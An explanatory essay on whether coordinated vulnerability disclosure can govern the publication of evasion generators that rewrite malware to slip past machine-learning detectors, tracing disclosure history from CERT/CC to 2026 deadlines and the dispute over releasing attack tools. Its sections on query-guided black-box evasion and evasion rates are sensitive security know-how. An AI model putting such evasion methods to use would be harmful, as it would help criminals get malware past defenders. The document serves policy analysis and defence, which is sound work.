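# Coordinated disclosure and the publication of malware generators that evade AI detectors

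## Software flaws, attack tools and learned malware detectors

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of making a software flaw public. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The practice suits mistakes in particular programs but fits less easily with evasion generators, which security researchers also publish. These programs rewrite malware (malicious software such as spyware or ransomware) so that a detector built by machine learning classes it as harmless. Whether coordinated disclosure can govern their publication depends on how a flaw differs from a tool and on how these detectors work.

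### Vulnerabilities, exploits and attack tools

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy. That definition is broad enough to cover a badly configured server. Here the word means only a flaw in a particular piece of software that an attacker can use, such as a faulty login page on a home router that lets in anyone who leaves the password box empty.

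An exploit is code that takes advantage of one vulnerability. For the router, it might be a short script that submits the empty password and changes the owner's settings. Some exploits only demonstrate that a flaw exists, and others are used in real attacks. Both kinds depend on the flaw, so once the manufacturer issues an update that rejects empty passwords, the script stops working on every router that receives it. Routers whose owners never install the update remain vulnerable. CERT/CC therefore separates repairing a product, which is what coordinated disclosure deals with, from updating each installed copy.

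An attack tool is reusable software for breaking in or avoiding detection that does not depend on one particular vulnerability. Both professional testers and criminals use such tools. MITRE's *Tool*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives PsExec as an example. Administrators use PsExec to run commands on other Windows computers across a network, and so do intruders who have already got in. PsExec does not rely on a flaw in the router, so no router update would stop it working. Another of MITRE's examples is Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that security teams use to rehearse attacks on their own organisations. Criminals obtain commercial tools by buying them, stealing licences or cracking trial versions. MITRE classes software as a tool rather than malware if its makers did not intend it for malicious use.

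### How a learned detector classifies a file

Antivirus products have long relied on signatures, which are patterns that match malware already known to the vendor. A signature fails when the malware changes enough, so vendors also use learned detectors, which derive their decision rule from examples. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files for training and testing such detectors, along with working models.

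Software first turns the file into a list of numbers. For a Windows program, the list has 2,568 entries, including the file's size, how often each byte value occurs and details of its digital signature. The model then converts the list into a single score. A high score means the file resembles the malicious training examples more than the harmless ones. The model consists of several hundred small decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers. Training adds the trees one at a time, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Joyce and colleagues trained the model on 2,626,000 files from 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks.

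The examples' labels come from other antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did in a repeat check at least a month after the file first appeared. A detector trained on such labels therefore learns to classify files partly as those products do, and to miss some of the malware they miss.

A score is not yet a verdict. The vendor also chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every file whose score reaches it. Two rates describe the outcome:

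- detection rate = malicious files flagged ÷ all malicious files scanned
- false positive rate = harmless files flagged ÷ all harmless files scanned

Lowering the detection threshold tends to raise both the detection rate and the false positive rate. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) cites the developers' figures for the 2018 EMBER model, which detected more than 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate just under 1%, and more than 92.99% at a rate under 0.1%. Reducing false positives to about a tenth therefore lowered detection by about five percentage points. The 2024 model, on newer and more varied files, detected 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%.

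A programmer can fix the router by replacing the faulty check. The detector learned its rule for separating malicious files from benign ones in training. When it scores a malicious file too low, the error comes from the combined output of several hundred decision trees, so there is no single faulty line to replace. Changing the trees to correct that score can also change the scores of other files.

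### Why false alarms limit every repair

Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. Nearly every file on an ordinary computer is harmless, so even a 1% rate would flag many harmless files.

The following figures are invented. A vendor's product scans 1,000,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious files a day across all its customers. It detects 90% of the malicious files, and its false positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms a day. The vendor then retrains the detector on new or additional examples to catch a new kind of altered malware. The detection rate rises to 95%, but the false positive rate rises to 0.3%. The product now stops 50 more malicious files a day and raises 2,000 more false alarms. Some vendors might accept that for a bank's servers, but few would for the general public.

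A single customer complaint about a false alarm can create a lot of engineering and support work, and some false alarms cause data loss or make a system unusable, according to *Details of False Alarms* (2026), a report from the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives. The laboratory calls a high detection score "effortless" for a vendor that does not mind false positives, and it tests for them partly to stop vendors from tuning products that way. In its March 2026 test on clean files, products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms. The laboratory marks a product down if it raises more than ten.

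Finished products can do far better than the hypothetical 0.1%. In a 2026 test of Windows security software by AV-TEST, another laboratory, the industry average was two false detections in 1,223,746 harmless files, or roughly one in 600,000. The test is fairly easy, though, because the files come from AV-TEST's archive of known harmless software, from which the laboratory removes doubtful cases such as remote administration programs. Vendors also keep lists of approved files that override the detector, and AV-Comparatives observes that widely used programs are usually on them. A detector that flags files more readily therefore mostly affects rare and new software, which no list yet covers.

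Any repair to a learned detector must stay within this limit. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an inherent trade-off between a model's robustness to deliberately misleading inputs and its accuracy on ordinary ones. It lists reduced accuracy among the drawbacks of adversarial training, which is retraining with evasive samples included. A software patch can also break things, but fixing the router's flaw does not inherently risk locking out owners who type the right password.

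### Evasion generators and queries

In NIST's terms, an evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it, without altering the model itself. This is harder with malware than with photographs, because the altered file must still run and do its damage, whereas a photograph only has to stay recognisable. An evasion generator automates the process by taking in malware and producing altered versions that are meant to work as before and score below the detector's threshold.

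Researchers give a defensive reason for building generators. Košťál and Jureček made tens of thousands of altered samples so that others could train sturdier detectors on them and study how detectors fail. Malware authors already evade some detectors without such generators. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with about 70 products, had at first let through. Their own model had more trouble detecting these files than malware from families absent from its training data. On a score that reaches 1 when every malicious file ranks above every harmless one, the model got 0.57 on the missed files and 0.90 on the unfamiliar families, with the same harmless files used in both tests.

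Most attackers do not know the internal workings of the detector they face, a situation NIST calls the black-box setting. They may still be able to query the detector, which means submitting a file and receiving a verdict and sometimes a score. Each answer reveals a little about where the detector's threshold lies. Many generators depend on this information. They alter a file, submit it, and use the answer to guide the next attempt. According to NIST, the main challenge for black-box attacks in general is reducing the number of queries, and recent successful techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

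Vendors have good reason to count queries and look for patterns in them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that works with MITRE's catalogue, records that attackers test their malware against commercial antivirus products before using it. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security controls, has drafted a requirement that systems limit how many calls a user can make to an AI model and how quickly, in part "to hinder experimentation for AI attacks". OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, also recommends rate limits and monitoring. A long run of near-identical files from one account is suspicious, and if the vendor keeps the files an attacker submits, it has samples of the unfinished attack.

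OWASP adds that these controls do little if the attacker can practise on the same model, or a similar one, elsewhere. The controls also do little against a generator that needs very few queries. *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* (Hu, Ebrahimi and Chen, 2021) presented one such generator, MalGPT, for the single-query case, in which an attempt counts only if the file evades the detector the first time it is submitted.

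The usual measure of a generator's success is its evasion rate. Hu and colleagues write it as

evasion rate = |E ∩ F| ÷ N

where E is the set of altered samples that pass the detector, F is the set of altered samples that still work, and N is the number of malware samples that went into the generator. The symbol ∩ means that a sample must belong to both sets. If 1,000 samples go in, 400 altered versions pass, and 300 of those 400 still run, the evasion rate is 30%. The other 100 passed only because the alteration broke them.

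Published evasion rates need some care because studies count differently. Košťál and Jureček report that 98.35% of the altered files in one part of their collection evaded the 2018 EMBER model. But that model detected only 42.1% of the unaltered files they started from, and they kept files it had missed from the beginning. They also left out any file on which every generator failed, whereas N in the formula would include it. The 98.35% therefore describes the collection well but is a much weaker measure of how far the generators improved a given file's chances of evading detection.

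An evasion rate also depends on both the generator and the detector. Košťál and Jureček cite a generator with an evasion rate of 53.84% against the EMBER model, 11.41% against a different research detector and an average of 2.31% against commercial products. They cite another that exceeded 90% against each of two commercial products.

### Five parts of the disclosure norm

Those last figures show why an evasion generator is hard to classify. A generator that evades only one detector is much like an exploit, because it depends on a weakness in one product and a change to that product may make it useless. But it is closer to PsExec than to the router script in that it accepts any number of malware samples and its users may be able to retarget it at another detector.

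Coordinated disclosure was designed for vulnerabilities. Customs for attack tools are looser, and the maker largely decides who gets the tool and when. Even for ordinary vulnerabilities, CERT/CC reports continuing disagreement over when to publish, in how much detail and to whom. Learned models add another complication. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, 2020) found that the existing system for managing vulnerabilities copes well with programming mistakes in machine-learning software but has little practice with flaws in an algorithm itself. The last such case they could name from traditional computing was probably the 2008 break of MD5, a method of fingerprinting files.

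So the question is whether a norm made for vulnerabilities can govern the publication of evasion generators. It is easier to answer one part at a time. Current official guidance shows most of the parts at work, notably CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency issued jointly with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. There are five:

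- A party to notify. CISA addresses its guidance to suppliers, the organisations that develop or maintain a product and can normally investigate a report and repair the fault.
- A fix. Spring and colleagues reserve this word for removing the vulnerable code or retiring the system. Anything that only reduces the harm, such as filtering what reaches the system, is a mitigation.
- A waiting period, or embargo, between the private report and publication. CISA lets supplier and researcher adjust its length, but warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw independently.
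- A limited audience. Before publication, only those who need to know of the flaw should learn of it. CISA notes that a leak becomes more likely as more people take part.
- A net benefit to defenders. CERT/CC describes the aim as a balance: defenders should be able to act on what they learn, without an increase in the attackers' advantage.

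## How flaws came to be reported privately before publication

Researchers and software companies argued for about three decades over the norm that CISA and CERT/CC now describe. Both sides wanted to protect users, but they disagreed about whether the greater danger was that attackers would read about a flaw or that vendors under no pressure would leave it unfixed.

### Secrecy and the reaction to it

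In the early years of computer networks, someone who found a flaw usually told the vendor privately and didn't publish it. CERT (now CERT/CC) opened in 1988 and became the clearing house for such reports. Its staff checked each one, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. Bruce Schneier (2001), in his computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, thought this arrangement failed because CERT waited for a fix before publishing. Vendors that did nothing faced no publicity, so many flaws went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and researchers who did publish faced smear campaigns.

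Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing all details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. Many posted to Bugtraq, a public mailing list that vendors, administrators and attackers could all read. Journalists covered the flaws, and vendors hurried to fix ones they might have ignored if told privately. Schneier credited full disclosure with getting an industry that had belittled flaws to fix them as quickly as possible. He was arguing for the practice and gave no figures, though CERT/CC had itself stopped waiting for fixes a year before he wrote.

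Vendors complained that researchers gave them no chance to respond. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, the pseudonymous researcher rain forest puppy (2000) noted that some vendors appealed to an "unwritten" standard of advance notice, and offered Bugtraq's readers a written one. The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), followed in October after more than 400 suggestions. It gave a vendor five working days to reply, and then at most five working days between updates. If the vendor went silent for longer, the researcher could publish.

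RFPolicy set no deadline for the repair itself, so a vendor that kept in touch could expect as much time as it reasonably needed. Rain forest puppy also advised against public warnings that left out the details, because other researchers were likely to find the flaw too and might not follow the same rules.

From 9 October 2000, CERT/CC would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the fix meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC thought 45 days was a tough deadline for a large organisation and saw nothing to gain from a shorter one. It also opposed keeping flaws secret, arguing that without responsible publication, people who found flaws often felt they had to publish on their own to force the vendor to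 act.

CERT/CC still refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they harmed far more people than they helped. Shawn Hernan (2000) announced the policy change in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, posted to the full-disclosure mailing list Bugtraq. In ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000), he said the industry "is moving away from polar extremes". CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still set a 45-day disclosure period in June 2026.

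According to Schneier, CERT/CC gave paying subscribers the details immediately instead of after 45 days. He liked the idea of advance notice but thought that having a group of insiders created other problems.

### The worms of 2001

Several worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer on their own, did enormous damage in 2001. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed researchers for helping. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) wrote that each of five recent worms used a flaw for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms contained the same file names and code as the instructions.

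Culp then disputed the usual defences of full disclosure. He argued that an administrator does not need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, any more than a patient needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. He also argued that publicity had not moved users to protect themselves, since vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and few people had installed them. He warned that if open discussion always led to attacks, vendors would find other ways to protect their customers.

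The point about patches weakens his case for secrecy as much as it helps it, because a private report gives the vendor time to write a patch, and these vendors had already written theirs. Code Red, the best known of the worms, exploited a hole that the security company eEye had found in Microsoft's web server. According to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*, eEye told Microsoft in May 2001 and waited for the patch on 18 June before publishing. Critics still denounced eEye for publishing too much detail, an objection that no waiting period would have settled.

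Schneier answered Culp with an idea he called the window of exposure. He pictured a graph of the danger from a single flaw over time. The danger begins when somebody finds the flaw and grows as the news spreads. It jumps when someone writes an automatic exploit, which can be copied for free and lets people without skill use the flaw. A patch reduces the danger, though never to zero, since many users do not install it. The area under the curve represents the total harm. Supporters of secrecy try to shrink that area by limiting who knows about the flaw, while supporters of full disclosure try to shrink it by forcing a quick repair.

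He favoured publishing flaws in detail. A vendor can deny a vague report and dismiss a precise one as theoretical, but it cannot easily dismiss working code. Outsiders can also use demonstration code to check that a patch works. To show what secrecy leads to, he cited a flaw that the researcher Niels Ferguson had found in Intel's video encryption system. Ferguson withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law, and Intel called the break theoretical and the system secure, so buyers could only choose whom to trust.

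Schneier conceded a good deal, however. He wanted researchers to warn the vendor a few weeks before publishing and then publish on schedule. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody can easily repair, such as air traffic control. He agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal, and singled out the makers of "virus creation kits". He thought the line was unclear, because most tools have good and bad uses, and when in doubt he preferred to publish.

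By late 2001, a leading defender of full disclosure and a leading critic of it both accepted notifying the vendor and objected to ready-made attack programs. They still disagreed about demonstration code. That question came up again in January 2003 with the Slammer worm. David Litchfield, who had discovered the flaw that Slammer used, concluded that the worm's author had worked from his published sample code. OODA Loop's *Expert Weighs Code Release in Wake of Slammer Worm* records his doubts about publishing such code again.

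### The steps of a coordinated disclosure

*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) set out the procedure in detail. Christey and Wysopal submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Much of it came from RFPolicy, as Christey (2002) acknowledged in *it's all about timing*, but RFPolicy dealt mainly with the researcher, and the draft gave vendors duties as well. They withdrew it within weeks, according to *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* (Fisher, 2002). The draft remains a good guide to the sequence, which runs as follows for the home router that accepts an empty password.

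1. The researcher checks that the flaw is real, repeatable and new. The private report includes everything the manufacturer needs to reproduce the flaw, test code included. The manufacturer should publish an address for such reports and accept them from people who are not its customers.
2. The manufacturer acknowledges the report within seven days and tries to reproduce the flaw. It also looks for the same mistake elsewhere, for instance in the router's other login pages, and sends the researcher an update every seven days.
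3. The manufacturer finds the faulty check, writes a patch and tests it. The researcher tries the patch and confirms that an empty password no longer works. Christey and Wysopal allowed 30 days from the report, with extensions for a manufacturer acting in good faith.
4. If the manufacturer does not answer, or disputes the finding, the researcher turns to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. A coordinator may have better contacts and more credibility. It also helps to find out whether other manufacturers' products have the same flaw.
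5. The parties arrange a publication date. If the allowed time runs out with no patch, the researcher and the coordinator announce the flaw anyway.
6. The manufacturer releases the patch with a public notice. It may ask the researcher to hold back, for up to 30 more days, any detail that would help attackers write an exploit.
7. Owners install the patch. Meanwhile attackers can compare the old software with the new, see what changed and work out the flaw. Christey and Wysopal therefore told vendors and customers not to assume that missing details would prevent an exploit.

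The third step causes the most friction. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, explained in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that the company could usually check quickly whether a patch closed a simple flaw, but took much longer to check that the patch did not break other programs. A failure rate of even 1% could affect millions of customers.

Small projects have a different problem, because the person who receives a report may never have handled one. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), for people who maintain projects in the web programming language PHP, opens with the reassurance that "A report is not a breach."

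### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

Through the 2000s most people called this procedure responsible disclosure. Most vendors took the term to mean that a flaw would be reported only to the vendor until it issued a patch, with no deadline for doing so. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (20 July 2010), Google's security engineers said that vendors increasingly invoked the term to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while criminals found the same flaws with the same methods. They also objected that the name made anyone who published look irresponsible, even when the vendor was at fault. They proposed allowing at most 60 days to fix a critical flaw in widely used software.

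Readers objected in the comments below the post. One pointed out that some critical infrastructure must be recertified after every change, which can take a long time. Others thought 60 days was far too long.

Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, called "responsible" subjective and noted that the drafters of an international standard had already removed the word from its title. That standard was published in 2014 as ISO/IEC 29147, *Vulnerability disclosure*.

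The new name came with one substantive change, which allowed researcher and vendor to warn the public before a patch was ready if attacks had begun. Microsoft chose this trigger because many independent parties can observe an attack. It did not accept a deadline. It held that publishing details significantly raises the probability of attack, and cited ten years of its own experience but gave no figures.

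Google later set its own deadlines. In 2013 it began giving vendors seven days to respond to flaws already under attack. It conceded that this might be too short for a patch, but thought it long enough for vendors to publish advice, such as switching off a service, as Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors* reports. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's, and gave every vendor 90 days to fix them.

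The team soon published details of a Microsoft flaw, reportedly two days before the patch was due. After the row that followed, it added a grace period in February 2015. Vendors would get two more weeks if they had scheduled a patch within that time, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*.

Project Zero's records are the best evidence on whether vendors can meet a deadline. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 bugs, 85% of them within 90 days. Among the 73 bugs both reported and fixed since the previous October, the share was 95%. That second figure makes vendors look faster than they were, because it covers only about four and a half months and a slow repair had little chance of being counted.

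Project Zero (2019) reported that of 1,927 issues since its 14-day grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more within the grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. By January 2020, the share fixed within the policy was 97.7%, according to Willis (2020). The deadline and grace period together evidently gave vendors enough time to fix nearly all of these flaws, but without a comparable group of vendors who had no deadline, nobody can say how much the deadline sped up the fixes.

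### What an embargo buys

The simplest model of the risk that someone else finds the flaw during an embargo assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, r. On any day, a flaw that is still private has the same small chance of losing its secrecy. After T days,

chance that the flaw is still private = exp(−rT)

and the chance that someone else has found it is 1 − exp(−rT).

Two studies published in 2017 gave different estimates of how often people independently rediscover the same flaw. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private stockpile of exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a rate of 15% to 20% a year from duplicate reports of flaws in software such as web browsers.

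If 6% of flaws are rediscovered within a year, which is close to the RAND figure, then exp(−365r) = 0.94. The daily rediscovery rate r is therefore about 0.00017, and the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is about 1.5%. If half of all flaws are instead rediscovered within 90 days, r is about 0.0077 a day, and the chance of rediscovery is about 21% even during a 30-day embargo.

| Rate of rediscovery | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
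|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 50% in 90 days (assumed) | 21% | 29% | 37% | 50% |

If a vendor takes 90 days instead of 30 to release a patch, the risk rises by one percentage point at the lower rate and by 29 points at the higher rate. The one-point increase is worth accepting for a well-tested patch.

Even so, a shorter embargo helps only if the vendor also works faster. Suppose the patch takes 90 days whatever the deadline. With a 90-day embargo and the higher rate, there is an even chance that someone else finds the flaw before the patch arrives. With a 30-day embargo, every attacker can read about the flaw for 60 days before users have a patch. An embargo also helps only if the vendor can produce a fix in that time, which is less certain for a learned detector than for a router.

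The model is crude in other ways. The second finder may be another honest researcher. Defenders of full disclosure have always stressed that an attacker may have known of the flaw before the first report. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, because easy flaws turn up early and hard ones can stay hidden for years.

The 50% is an assumption, because nobody has published a figure for 2026 to compare with those from 2017. There are signs of a rise, though. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes two serious flaws in PHP. The security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both.

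### The shorter deadlines of 2026

In November 2026 Project Zero and the AI company Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Project Zero had followed a "90 + 30" policy since 2021, which gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users a further 30 to install the patch before details were published. On 13 November it replaced this policy with a single fixed period that starts when the flaw is reported (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Anthropic, whose previous limit was also 90 days, set out its new deadlines on 16 November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

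| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New deadline | 90 days at once, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for other flaws, for reports made from 1 January 2027 |
| Technical details if a patch comes early | On the fixed date, or sooner if the vendor asks | 30 days after the patch (previously 45) |
| Flaws already under attack | Google's separate policy | Seven days, as before |
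| Other exceptions | Details already public; rare hardware cases | Software that is hard to update; flaws that require a change to a technical specification |

Both organisations give faster rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic says older policies assumed that bugs would be fixed at human speed and that anyone else was unlikely to find the same bug. AI models now help with the repairs, and different models increasingly find the same bugs. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve. It knows its own findings better than outsiders do, but it sells such models and gives no rate that others could check.

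Silvanovich adds a reason not to withhold details after a patch is released. Attackers have always been able to work out a flaw by comparing patched and unpatched software, and AI models have made this so quick that she treats the delay between patch and exploit as zero, though she concedes that this assumption is imperfect. If it is roughly right, withholding the details while users install the patch hides very little and gives them a false sense of safety. Project Zero therefore dropped its 30 extra days. Anthropic only shortened its own wait, from 45 days to 30, so the two disagree about whether withholding details still protects anyone.

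The remaining reason was the number of flaws. Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. It will still track whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but this will not affect the publication date. It has also ended the 2015 grace period.

Severity will not affect the disclosure date either. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it does but not how likely an attacker is to find it. Anthropic, by contrast, gives vendors 15 more days for less serious flaws. That makes sense if the aim is to limit expected harm, which depends on both the chance of discovery and the damage that follows.

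Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports, and Silvanovich summarises their objections. Their main worry was that a sudden cut would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still speeding up their work. They also feared that a strict deadline would push Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones from other sources, and that some vendors might stop trying if they could not meet it. In response, Project Zero phased in the change. It accepts that delay still has some short-term benefit, though that benefit is shrinking.

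Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, and says it will make others for hardware on rare occasions. It also urges vendors to prepare ways of protecting users without a patch, since an attacker may find a flaw first and give no notice.

People who maintain free software often have few resources, so Anthropic promises to send a patch or mitigation with each report where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before it sends one project many findings. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. The new deadlines do not cover flaws that a model has found and no human has reviewed.

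Anthropic had not always enforced its old limit. When it announced the change, it had still not published some serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier. It gave those maintainers another 30 days before publication.

OpenAI has focused on who should learn of a flaw before the public does. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced the company's policy for flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers both commercial and open-source products. In October 2026, after two months of work on the PHP flaws, the company proposed a further procedure for critical flaws that affect many products.

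Zorz describes its five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it. Selected organisations then get early notice so that a hosting company, for example, can test a mitigation. Government agencies are told next, followed by a wider group of distributors and operators. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

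Maintainers decide who receives early notice by weighing how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. Some participants might receive only the traces that an attack leaves in network logs, while others might receive a working exploit. This takes a lot of negotiation, which Project Zero has just decided is too much work for ordinary flaws. Early notice also risks a leak, and OpenAI acknowledges that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". OpenAI has not yet set the length of the embargo and is asking maintainers, researchers and operators for their views.

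## How attack tools are released

Project Zero's deadlines and OpenAI's plan for early notice both depend on somebody being able to write a patch, but with attack tools there is often nobody who can. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, give the example of sqlmap, which checks websites for a mistake in handling visitors' input. Programmers have made that mistake on so many unrelated sites that the makers of sqlmap could not have warned them all, and no single patch would have fixed it everywhere.

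Metasploit, the best-known free collection of attack software, combines many exploits with a framework that runs them. Coordinated disclosure can determine when an exploit is added to the collection, but it has no rule for releasing the framework, which users can extend with new exploits as researchers publish them.

The law has not settled how attack tools should be released. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, requires its members to outlaw making or distributing programs designed mainly for committing such crimes. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* names Germany and the UK as countries with such laws, but reports no known prosecutions of security researchers. When testers and criminals both use a tool, people disagree about what it is mainly for.

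An author's employer may decide whether a tool is released. Two members of the team that tests Salesforce's defences built Meatpistol, which cut the time needed to create new malware implants from days to seconds. They planned to publish the code after a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference so that other researchers could improve it. According to a case study from Santa Clara University, an executive told them just before the event not to release the code, and soon afterwards to cancel the talk. They gave the talk anyway. Neither side had an agreed procedure to appeal to, although one would have existed for an ordinary software flaw.

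### Free, sold or private

Mimikatz, Benjamin Delpy's program for extracting login credentials from Windows, is the usual example of the benefits and harms of open release. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a December 2019 blog post defending free tools, says Delpy published it after intelligence services had stolen a copy from him at a conference in Russia. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's simulated attacks, recalls that state-backed intruders began using it almost immediately. But scriptjunkie, in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, credits Mimikatz with prompting new protections in Windows, eventually including Credential Guard. Publishing a tool can therefore lead to a fix, but in this case attackers had the tool before users had the fix, which is what coordinated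 disclosure tries to prevent.

Other makers sell their tools and check who is buying. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012 and has belonged to the security company Fortra since 2020, is a command-and-control program. An operator uses it to direct computers they have already broken into. Happe and Cito treat such programs as a special case because red teams (people who attack an organisation at its request to test it) use them for undercover exercises, and ransomware gangs could use them in much the same way. Fortra vets its customers and holds them to usage limits and export controls. This restricts access only to Cobalt Strike, since anyone can download free programs of the same type, such as Mythic and Havoc, without being checked.

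Many red teams never release their tools. The *Misconceptions* post explains that a tool stays useful longer if the makers of detection software have not seen it, and that teams usually publish only at the end of its useful life or when outside circumstances force them to. The volunteers who play the attackers in CCDC, a competition in which students defend a network, keep a large private stock of tools and publish parts of it over time to help the defenders. Private use keeps a tool away from criminals unless someone steals it, but it also leaves detector makers with nothing to study.

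Fussell expects more researchers to restrict the release of their attack tools. Developers train AI models on public blog posts, code and conference talks, and an inexperienced attacker can then ask a model to do work that once took years of practice. He already sees speakers describing techniques without releasing the full code, and toolmakers giving new software only to operators they know. This would hurt newcomers to the field and security vendors that build their detections from public research. Fussell relies on his own observations of the field and presents most of this as a prediction.

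### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

People have complained about free attack tools since at least the 1990s. A 2013 conference debate, announced in the Dailydave mailing list post *Defending the honor of...penetration testing tools*, traced the history from SATAN, an early scanning program, to Metasploit. The argument intensified again in 2019, mostly on Twitter. In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) asked whether it is ethical to release a tool that lets attackers exploit flaws they otherwise could not.

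Andrew Thompson objected to putting red teams' software on the public internet, where anyone could take it, though he had nothing against red teams or the software itself. He worked for FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigates break-ins, and he had seen which tools the intruders used. *Adding to the Dialogue*, a post by daniel-infosec supporting Thompson, mentions APT33, a hacking group that, according to Thompson, used the free tools Metasploit, Mimikatz and Empire.

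Richard Bejtlich, who had built General Electric's incident response team, took the same side. Daniel Miessler quotes his exasperated reply to a statement that state-backed groups, malware authors and red teams would all keep using Empire. Bejtlich asked why, in that case, anyone was still updating it. He had once worried more about overreaction, and in *Thoughts on "Cyber Weapons"* (2010), a post on his blog TaoSecurity, he feared that politicians would apply "ban the guns" remedies to valuable security tools.

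In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich argued that security people had spent a decade trying to make break-ins more expensive, while researchers gave intruders free research and development. He said free tools also give criminals who will attack anybody the abilities that once belonged to a few well-funded groups, which attack only selected targets. They make intruders harder to identify too, he argued, since a tool that everyone uses points to no one. He thought it pointless for researchers to keep their work secret, and asked them instead to publish each tool with advice on detecting and countering it.

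Amit Serper answered that red teams exist to improve the defenders. If state-backed groups could not use Empire, he said, they would write their own tools, which no defender would have seen. The *Misconceptions* post added that organisations need free tools to find weaknesses in their own networks, and that limits on access would hurt the poorest of them most. Popular tools are also easier to detect, because detection companies can study them. An attacker who uses one without changing it saves money but is more likely to be discovered.

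The best argument for publishing attack tools, in daniel-infosec's view, was that criminals would otherwise write their own. He agreed that they would, but pointed out that they would have to pay for the programming, which would leave them less money for other things. He also doubted that most organisations could use a newly published tool for defence, since in his experience most barely managed basic security.

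The two sides also disagreed about whether restriction could work. The *Misconceptions* post observed that most Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet were running cracked copies, so criminals avoided the checks that honest buyers went through. It also cited the Shadow Brokers, who stole a collection of attack tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published it. A small company could hardly promise to keep its tools secret if the NSA could not. But one of the stolen exploits, EternalBlue, was later used to spread the WannaCry ransomware in May 2017, so the case also shows the danger of attack tools becoming public. Scriptjunkie argued that a ban on "evasive" code would be hard to define. It would catch some defensive products, which also conceal themselves and look for hidden activity, and an author could escape it by relabelling an attack tool as defensive.

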